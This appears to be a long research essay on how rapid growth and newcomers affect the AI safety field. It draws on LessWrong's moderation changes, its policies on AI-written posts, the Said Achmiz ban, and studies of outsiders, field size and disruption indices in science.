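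Halfaker and colleagues came closest by having people judge newcomers' edits without knowing when the edits were made. Researchers could do the same with arguments by taking comments from before and after a surge, removing names and dates, and asking readers to rate how fairly each comment represents the view it opposes. On a forum where people make forecasts, researchers could also check whether members' calibration changed. The results might contradict veterans' complaints or rising vote counts.

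Growth could be easier to handle in a research field than in a hobby forum. Reddit subscribed people who had shown no interest in horror stories, while people who enter AI safety usually choose it and often have to pass a selection process. Mentors can also spend months with a newcomer, much longer than the few seconds a moderator may have.

Other differences make growth more dangerous for AI safety than for a forum. Bored newcomers can easily leave a forum, and their departures help it return to normal. Researchers with a salary and a reputation have reasons to stay even if they haven't absorbed the field's norms, and they may later hire others. No moderator can remove them from the whole field, and downvotes on a forum will not stop a funder from renewing a grant. Newcomers who need a job also have more reason to imitate their seniors' opinions than hobbyists on a beer forum do.

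Jobs and grants also make adversarial selection more likely, and even an encyclopedia written by volunteers has attracted people who exploit it. The clothing company North Face replaced Wikipedia's photographs of popular outdoor destinations with similar ones that showed its products, because Wikipedia articles appear near the top of search results. Its public relations firm then made a video boasting about it. Someone who imitates a research community's norms would be much harder to detect than someone who calls a horror story fiction.

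## How LessWrong changed its moderation as new users arrived

Before 2023, LessWrong had few enough newcomers that its moderators usually let a weak first post through and downvoted it. Then public interest in AI rose, and people began arriving from search results, links and news stories.

On April 4, 2023, the moderator Raymond Arnold announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He wrote that new users seemed more "filtered for 'interest in discussing AI'" than for any attachment to the site's norms. He had noticed this for a few years, but it had become much more extreme in recent months. LessWrong was therefore attracting different kinds of users as well as more of them. Some newcomers had read Yudkowsky's article in TIME and came to tell members that they were a doomsday cult. One moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme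 claim, but members had already heard it many times.

### The new rules

The moderators began reading every new user's first post or comment before anyone else could see it. They also planned to require some karma, probably between 1 and 10 points, before people could vote. New users could at first make only three comments a day and one post a week. Arnold wanted to lift these limits once other people upvoted a user's comments, and to tighten them to as little as one comment a month if the comments kept getting downvotes. LessWrong's index of moderation posts, *LW Moderation*, lists one from June 23 on automatic rate limits.

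Arnold compared LessWrong to a university, which can bring beginners and experts together partly because it doesn't admit everyone. A first post was like an admissions essay, and its author had to make the main point clear in about three sentences. Moderators expected members to know the ideas in the Sequences and held posts about AI to a higher standard because so many arrived. One moderator advised people whose AI posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, think about one narrow question for another four, and then write up the result. The moderator was "basically happy" to lose people who seemed confused and would not do that work.

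The team considered rejecting all beginners' questions about AI, but decided that newcomers needed somewhere to ask them and sent them to special open threads.

On May 4 the moderators opened a public list of the posts and comments they had rejected, usually with reasons. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, they explained that approving bad posts wasted many readers' time, but that nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes if they blocked posts in private. Their standard grounds for rejection included muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion and failing to express uncertainty. Newcomers, who had once learned such norms from replies to their comments, now had to follow some of them before they could join the conversation.

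One reader who looked through the list wrote that it hurt their eyes but increased their respect for the moderators. A newcomer whose first posts had attracted downvotes would have preferred a clear rejection with some friendly advice. On the EA Forum, Sator later asked the moderators in *Sator's quick takes* whether they had considered publishing rejections too. According to *Forum update new features December 2020*, the forum had been reviewing new users before showing their posts since at least 2020, though mainly to keep out spam.

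A few weeks after the April announcement, a LessWrong moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day, while only two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. If the rejected comments also came from fairly new users, the team was accepting about one in five of that group's comments.

The site's warning about its high standards had not obviously reduced the number of people submitting posts, but it may have changed who submitted them. One reader said that comparing a first post to a university application might make newcomers put off writing one for too long. A moderator shared the worry, because the people who take such messages most seriously may also write good posts. The draft *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong* similarly warns that the people who least need its advice will worry about it most, while those who need it will probably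 ignore it.

### Why the right standard depends on volume

One moderator described moderation as a classification problem with two kinds of mistake, rejecting a good post and accepting a bad one. Without becoming more skilled, a moderator can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. When few people join, the site can absorb some bad posts, so moderators should be lenient. If ten times as many people arrive, bad posts could overwhelm good conversation, and it may be worth rejecting more good posts to prevent this.

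Suppose a lenient filter passes 90% of good posts and 10% of bad ones, while a strict filter passes 60% and 2%.

| New posts | Accepted by the lenient filter | Accepted by the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 10 bad | 9 good, 1 bad | 6 good, 0.2 bad |
| 10 good, 100 bad | 9 good, 10 bad | 6 good, 2 bad |
| 100 good, 100 bad | 90 good, 10 bad | 60 good, 2 bad |

With ten good posts and ten bad ones, the lenient filter works well. When the number of bad posts rises to 100, most of what it accepts is bad, even though the moderators are as skilled as before. The strict filter then blocks eight more bad posts than the lenient one, but also rejects three more good ones.

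Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad post does. With 100 bad posts, the strict filter is better if each bad post does more than 0.375 times as much harm as a good post does good (3 ÷ 8). With only ten, it blocks 0.8 more bad posts on average, so the harm from each would have to be more than 3.75 times the good from a good post.

If good and bad posts both increase tenfold, as in the last row of the table, the lenient filter still accepts nine good posts for every bad one, and the strict filter rejects 30 more good posts to block eight bad ones. The moderators' argument that a surge justifies stricter moderation therefore holds only if the surge brings a worse mix of posts, or more posts than people can read and answer. Arnold thought the mix had become worse, and the moderators also worried about volume.

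LessWrong could lose good writers without noticing, much as the fan site had unknowingly blocked good contributions. To estimate this loss before introducing automatic rate limits, one user suggested that the team test the proposed rules on the first comments of people who had joined three or four years earlier and become good contributors. If the rules would have blocked many of those comments, the user suggested, the team should not adopt them.

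This test would miss people whom earlier barriers had driven away, but it would be better than judging the rules only by the comments that remained. Another test could use the list of rejected posts: outside readers could rate a mix of accepted and rejected first posts without knowing which were which. Nobody appears to have published either test, so the accuracy of LessWrong's filter is unknown.

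### Whether the filter keeps out criticism

Arnold raised the main objection to the policy himself. He wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that it created "obvious hazards of groupthink". But he thought much of the criticism LessWrong received was poorly argued or repeated points members had already discussed at length.

He answered that people should be free to question any of the site's basic assumptions, but that they could do so productively only if they understood the reasons behind them. A commenter added that someone who asks how a computer could do any harm when we can just unplug it probably doesn't know the standard replies, while someone who explains why those replies fail is challenging an assumption. One moderator said they would be fairly excited if somebody worked through Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and disproved some of its claims.

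Another commenter thought that people with a good new argument should not have to show that they know the old ones. A moderator asked how such people could know that their argument was new. The question is reasonable, but readers who know the old arguments can often recognize a new one even if its author can't.

The strongest criticism came from an academic who used the forum and wrote that LessWrong members often reinvented existing concepts and proposed solutions that a journal would immediately reject. Many newcomers knew relevant things that the regulars did not, and having to explain an idea to outsiders could expose its weaknesses. The academic also complained that the site's core texts were long, scattered and sometimes outdated. Interpretability research has reinvented existing methods, which supports the claim about reinvention.

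A moderator replied that the answer depended on the ratio of newcomers to regulars. Regulars can take the time to explain things when they greatly outnumber newcomers, but LessWrong could not let half its posts ignore everything the community had already worked out. This dilution argument supports teaching fewer people at once more strongly than it supports requiring everyone to do the same reading.

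Twenty hours of preparatory reading will also put off many people who doubt that AI is dangerous. LessWrong's moderators say they try not to reject posts merely because they disagree. Even if they always succeed, the skeptics who remain will be unusually patient.

Some rejected people disagree with the moderators' judgment altogether. *Issue with AI alignment*, by a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away, argued that the forum was losing a diversity of opinion that could have been an advantage. This complaint can't show whether the decision was right, since people would make it whether their posts were good or bad, but the public list at least lets others check the decision.

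### Posts written with AI

Moderators could once learn something about a newcomer from several pages of clear prose that the newcomer had written, but people can now produce such pages in seconds with AI.

In July 2025 a LessWrong moderator estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about discovering an "emergent" or self-aware AI while talking to a chatbot. The posts usually looked AI-generated. Based on a colleague's records, the average for the previous month seemed closer to eight a day, up from less than one in the past. The moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning, and one moderator thought they rejected more than half, and probably more than three-quarters, for submitting poor AI-written material.

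Moderators may therefore have rejected about the same share of submissions in 2025 as in 2023, but the two estimates can't show a trend because the first was for comments and the second was for users.

The chatbots themselves may have sent people to the site. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to post this kind of material, and every one included LessWrong in its suggestions. The check was informal, but it suggests a new form of recruitment, in which chatbots recommend a community to people who have never read its members' writing.

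By early 2026 these stories had become less common, and more newcomers were submitting what looked like interpretability experiments. The submissions used the right technical terms but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases, the moderators disagreed about whether the work was genuine.

Polished writing of this kind weakens any filter. Suppose it raises the share of bad posts that pass the strict filter from 2% to 10%. The site would then accept six of ten good posts and ten of 100 bad ones, a worse result than the lenient filter gave before. Moderators also have little time to look closely. One said the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day rejecting about a dozen AI-written posts, or 25 to 75 seconds on each.

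In March 2025, LessWrong published its first rules for AI-written text, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. First-time writers could not use any. Established members could use AI for help with writing if they vouched for everything in the result and spent at least one minute on every 50 words. In practice the rules came close to a ban, because they also prohibited the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced this "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users".

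*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the rules again in March 2026. Authors now have to put text that an AI wrote or heavily edited in labeled blocks. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including posts by established members. The moderators' main reason was that a post is a form of testimony. An author who is asked why they are so confident in a claim should not have to admit that an AI wrote the sentence and that they aren't really confident. Such claims are a serious problem for a community that values calibration, because a statement of 80% confidence is useful only if someone is actually 80% confident.

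Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy grouped very different uses of AI together. He often dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it up, and then edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. Habryka did not trust people to judge this correctly, and said that even members with a lot of karma had made mistakes, though less often than new users.

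The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people who had used it only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Like the guide for new users, the request had the most effect on people who were already careful. In July 2026 the forum began automatically labeling posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and left readers to decide whether to read them.

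Detectors of AI writing will make mistakes, and they don't measure whether the ideas are good. AI-written posts can also make readers less willing to give real newcomers a chance. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, an EA Forum user described looking through one day's posts. A few came from day-old accounts and might have been written entirely by people, but they had no summary, so the user could not quickly tell whether they were worth reading. A newcomer with a good idea now has to compete with AI-written posts and convince readers that theirs is not one of them.

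### The ban of a long-standing critic

LessWrong's longest dispute about norms was with a longtime member, Said Achmiz, who had commented on the site since 2010 and often asked authors to define a term or give an example. Many members valued this, while others found him dismissive and exhausting. A moderator first warned him around 2017, years before the surge of interest in AI.

In April 2023, while the moderators were dealing with that surge, Achmiz clashed with another veteran, Duncan Sabien, who wrote *Killing Socrates*. In *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, Arnold called them perhaps the two most complained-about users since the site's relaunch, though he thought both had many good qualities. The discussion under that post ran to 560 comments and about 64,000 words, and it took up the time of people who could otherwise have been helping newcomers.

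In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. He wanted to keep LessWrong from becoming either a place where people mostly sneer or one where they only praise each other, as on LinkedIn. He acknowledged that Achmiz helped prevent the constant praise, but thought Achmiz made the sneering more likely.

Habryka estimated that answering a critical comment adequately takes about five times as long as writing one. The critic can leave at any time, but authors feel they have to respond because readers may take silence as an admission that the critic is right. Habryka also accused Achmiz of implying that authors deserved to lose respect, and then denying that he had meant this. Habryka had considered asking independent judges to decide the case, but thought good ones would be hard to find and would have little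 reason to do the work well.

The most detailed reply came in May 2026 from Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis argued that an author who can't answer a simple question has learned something useful about their argument. Authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could already block him from their own posts, and eight had done so. A site-wide ban also kept his criticism from people who wanted it.

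Davis also checked part of the evidence. Habryka had named several authors whom he believed Achmiz had discouraged. One was Scott Alexander, who told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had changed from negative to positive. Davis did find five other authors who had complained publicly, but two of them either had not wanted a site-wide ban or had thought blocking was enough. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

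This weakens the claim that Achmiz drove away many leading writers but doesn't rule it out, because people who give up on a forum rarely announce it. A better test would compare how often authors posted before and after he criticized them, and check whether they posted more once he was gone. Neither Habryka nor Davis offered such a comparison.

Davis blamed the ban on a newer culture that cared more about authors' feelings than about correcting mistakes. Vaniver, one of the people who oversee LessWrong, also described a clash between an older culture and a newer one, but preferred the newer. Length of membership doesn't explain the split very well. Davis himself reports that Arnold and Vaniver opened their accounts within six months of Achmiz's first comment. The three had the same core texts to learn from but came to opposite conclusions about what good criticism looks like.

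The moderators allowed some criticism of the ban. Habryka hid one post about it and turned it into a comment, saying he didn't want to argue the case repeatedly in separate posts. But Davis's 18,000-word attack on the moderators stayed on the site and received 93 comments.

Davis had no such objection to how LessWrong treats newcomers. He noted that no established member was writing a manifesto against rejecting newcomers' posts, because veterans on both sides agreed that the rejections kept the site readable. They may be right, but their agreement also means that a newcomer whom the moderators reject by mistake is unlikely to find anyone willing to defend them at length.

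## What growth and outsiders have done to scientific fields

LessWrong's moderators can't observe what the newcomers they reject would have contributed. Economists have come closer in medical research by studying what outsiders do after a subfield loses its most prominent insider.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify the narrow subfields where each scientist had worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

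After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. By the fifth year, the gain had offset the loss. The subfields that lost a star had followed similar paths to the comparison subfields before the deaths, which suggests that the deaths caused the change. The extra papers were unusually influential.

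| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but relied on newer research, much of it from outside the subfield. Few seem to have been beginners, since only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. However, this count covers only papers with an author on a list of medical school faculty, so it would miss a paper written only by students.

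Few of the stars had been in a position to block outsiders directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and three edited journals. Outsiders may have thought it unwise to challenge a famous expert. When a star with an above-average citation record died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13%, compared with 4% when a less-cited star died.

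A star scientist's collaborators may also keep outsiders away after the star dies. When the more eminent stars died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% in subfields with loose collaboration networks but by only 7% in tight-knit ones. They rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, and fell by about 8% where more had. This evidence is weaker, because the gap between loose and tight-knit networks could be due to chance, and subfields with powerful insiders may differ in other ways. But it gives some reason to worry about AI safety, where a few donors fund many organizations and most co-authors come from the same community.

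The deaths changed the direction of research more than its amount. Total output in the subfields rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The entrants published no more overall than before because they had moved some of their work from other subfields, and nobody knows what those subfields lost. The new papers did not generally overturn earlier findings.

A death also removes an insider without adding anyone, so the study is better evidence about turnover than about growth. It suggests that AI safety could double in size and still get few contributions from outsiders if they expected the field's leading figures to dismiss them.

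### When a field publishes more

A larger field should have more people with new ideas, but each of them competes with more papers for attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They expected new ideas to catch on less easily in large fields for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors have to present their ideas as additions to famous work. New ideas also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

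Part of their evidence uses the disruption index, which is meant to show whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Suppose *i* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *j* cite both, and *k* cite only the references. The paper's score is

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

If *i* = 3, *j* = 1 and *k* = 1, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites none of the work it cited, while −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites some of that work.

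| Measure | Field with 1,000 papers a year | Field with 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 13% |
| Papers with a score in the top 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 0.6% |

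In large fields, the most-cited papers stay the same from year to year. The few new papers that join them do so almost immediately, which leaves little chance for an idea that people need time to appreciate. Citations also become more concentrated. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

In absolute numbers, the last row of the table works out to about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the smaller field and about 600 in the larger one. On these figures, growth still adds new ideas, but a hundredfold increase in output yields only roughly seven times as many highly disruptive papers.

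Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have good reasons to agree on its most important papers. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, separated the effects of size and age by comparing each subject with itself and adjusting for the calendar year. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. The table's figures imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase in papers, so most of the raw difference probably comes from something other than size.

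They also checked whether newcomers were responsible, using electrical engineering, the largest field. Individual authors cited the most popular papers more often as the field grew, and the field's current size mattered at least 16 times as much as its size when an author entered it. Veterans who had learned their habits in a smaller field therefore changed too. The arrival of newcomers alone can't explain this, though the result concerns what people cite rather than how well they reason.

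A field can keep learning while its list of famous papers stays the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology describes a way to measure protein and has held first place every year since 1982. Biologists cite it because they use the method, and they have made many discoveries in that time.

AI safety is still near the small end of this range. The study of its co-authorship network found fewer than 2,000 conference papers on AI safety and ethics combined in 2024. At 40% annual growth, output would increase tenfold in about seven years. If AI safety followed the adjusted estimates, the correlation between yearly rankings would rise fairly little, by about 0.09 from size and 0.04 from age. Forum posts may matter more, since they are quicker to write and far more numerous. On the Reddit forums that grew suddenly, members concentrated on a smaller share of the discussions.

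### Experienced people in new combinations

Newcomers may have a better chance of being heard if they work with established people. In *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (2005), Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues studied the teams behind 2,258 Broadway musicals and nearly 89,000 papers in social psychology, economics, ecology and astronomy. Their model describes each field by the chance that a team member is an incumbent, someone who has already taken part, and by how strongly incumbents prefer past collaborators.

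In three of the four sciences, teams publishing in journals with a higher impact factor (roughly, more citations per article) had more incumbents but a weaker preference for past collaborators. Astronomy showed no clear pattern. In social psychology, incumbents filled 56% of the places on teams in the highest-impact journal and 26% in the lowest. Newcomers still filled 44% of the places in the highest-impact journal in social psychology, 56% in ecology and 63% in economics.

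These results favor experienced people in new combinations. This may be because groups with stable membership gradually communicate less with outsiders, an argument that *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* attributes to the researcher Ralph Katz. However, a famous author may get into a prestigious journal partly on reputation. The impact factor also describes the journal as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular team did better work.

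Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, studied 482,566 physics papers from 1893 to 2010. They measured how "fresh" a team was by the share of its members who had never worked with any of the others. Papers by fresher teams had higher disruption scores, as did papers by teams whose members had started publishing more recently. The pattern held among teams with similar publication records, and it also appeared in computer science and chemistry.

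Large teams usually score lower than small ones, but among completely fresh teams the larger ones scored higher. However, only 4.6% of eight-author teams were completely fresh, compared with 54% of two-author teams. The benefit of freshness came mainly from people who were new to everyone on the team. Introducing two members to each other added almost nothing if each already knew someone else on the team.

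Zeng and colleagues point out that freshness may not cause originality, because someone with an unusual idea may put together a new team to work on it. Fresh teams also received no more citations than others after accounting for members' past productivity. Their papers may have been more original without being more useful, or readers may have overlooked them.

A member of a fresh team can have decades of experience in the field, so AI safety could get some of this benefit without recruiting anyone, by encouraging its existing researchers to work with different people. MATS creates many new pairings each year, but a mentor who chooses fellows with familiar views may get a new team without the differences of belief that make recruits useful in March's model.

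Baten (2025) found that teams with many first-time authors drew on broader and less standard literature, combined ideas in more unusual ways and had higher disruption scores. Scores were high when the beginners worked with other early-career researchers or with people who had produced disruptive work before. A beginner's originality may therefore depend more on who the senior colleagues are than on whether there are any.

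### The dispute over disruption

Several of these findings depend on the disruption index, which has serious problems. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) describes Huang and Xie's argument that scores fall automatically as reference lists get longer. Suppose each later paper that cites an article has a 5% chance of also citing each of the article's references. If the article has ten references, 60% of those papers will cite none of them (0.95¹⁰). If it has 40, only 13% will. Ignoring papers that cite only the references, the article's score falls from about 0.2 to −0.74, even though its ideas are the same.

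If authors in large fields cite more papers, that could explain part of the fall in disruption that Chu and Evans found. Part of the advantage of fresh or young teams could likewise come from citing fewer papers. Citation habits can't explain why the same papers stay at the top of large fields, because that result doesn't use the disruption index. The main evidence on star scientists doesn't use it either.

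Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They reanalyzed a study by Cui and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that scientists become less disruptive as they age and that countries with younger researchers produce more disruptive work. By the same index, the most disruptive countries were Iraq, where 57.5% of papers had positive scores, and Nigeria, with 56%. China had 26.9%, though its researchers had been publishing for about as long on average. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may partly reflect authors citing local rather than international work. A paper can also get a positive score from only three later papers.

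*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeated earlier tests with several alternative measures and concluded that the disruption index may mostly capture how far a paper generalizes ideas, rather than whether it lays new foundations. But scores for foundational work also fell as scientists' careers went on, so age may still matter.

One reason may be that scientists keep citing the literature they read early in their careers. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that the average age of a scientist's references rises by about a month for each year of their career. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the study, told Pittwire (2026) that older people are "just creative differently" because they know more things to combine.

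Another possibility is evaporative cooling: disruptive scientists may leave academia earlier, as the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa pointed out in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*. That could explain why young and old scientists differ at any one time. It explains less well the decline that Cui and colleagues found among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, since all of them had stayed.

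Defenders of the index reply that other measures show a similar trend across science. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found that disruption has declined over time. Some of the studies measured disruption without citations, using the text of patents or how often new companies displace old ones. Three of the five people who compiled the list had earlier reported such a decline, and the list counts some critics' results as evidence of a decline. One team of critics found that, after adjustments, the trend in papers from 1995 to 2015 was no larger than noise.

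The exceptions may be more relevant to AI safety. One study found that disruption in AI research fell until 2014, then rose as deep learning took over and the field grew very rapidly. Another found that disruption was still increasing in fetal surgery, a young specialty. So a field can become more open to new ideas while it grows, at least when a new method changes what people can do. But another study found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades, so the evidence about AI is mixed.

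### More ideas, less attention for each

Outsiders can bring new ideas to a field, but growth makes each idea harder to notice. Suppose every researcher publishes two papers a year and reads 200, chosen at random, and one paper in 20 contains a new idea.

| | Small field | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 5,000 |
| Papers a year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers with a new idea | 50 | 500 |
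| Readers per paper | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the field that reads each paper | 20% | 2% |
| New ideas each researcher reads in a year | 10 | 10 |

The larger field produces ten times as many new ideas, but each researcher still reads only ten of them. Each idea gets as many readers as before, so a small group can still come to accept it. But it is much less likely to change what the whole field believes, because 98% of researchers haven't read about it.

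If outsiders doubled the share of papers with a new idea to one in ten, each researcher would read 20 new ideas a year in either field. In this example, changing who joins helps readers in a way that growth alone does not. This supports the view that selection matters more than the speed of growth, provided the people who select can recognize new ideas.

Researchers don't choose papers at random. If they read more of the famous papers when there are too many to keep up with, as Chu and Evans suspect, they will read fewer new ideas than the table shows. Good reviews, recommendations from colleagues and votes on a forum can have the opposite effect by helping people find the best new work. But they also give a few people more influence over what everyone else reads.

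### Citations, calibration and young fields

None of these studies measured whether scientists' beliefs became more accurate. A careful paper that says an effect is probably small may attract fewer citations than an overconfident one that says it is large. Researchers also cite papers to criticize them. The outsiders who entered medical subfields wrote influential papers, but Azoulay and colleagues did not check how many of those papers' findings held up, or whether the outsiders were better calibrated than the people they replaced.

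If an outsider proposes a new cause for a disease, other laboratories can test it with experiments. Claims about future AI models are harder to test, so an outsider's mistake could spread further before anyone corrects it, and a correct objection could be easier to ignore.

Newcomers to AI safety also differ from the outsiders in medicine, most of whom were apparently established scientists who had learned to do research elsewhere. Many people entering AI safety are starting their careers and learn to do research in the field they might be expected to correct. Senior recruits from statistics or psychology are more like the medical outsiders, but MATS has had trouble reaching senior people.

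Azoulay and colleagues warn that gatekeeping might help a field in its infancy, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. But young fields don't always start out closed. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, a study of 1.5 million papers, found that small teams of early-career researchers from diverse backgrounds typically dominate a field's early stages. Whether AI safety would gain from stronger gatekeeping depends on whether its current assumptions are good enough to build on, and citation data can't show whether they are.
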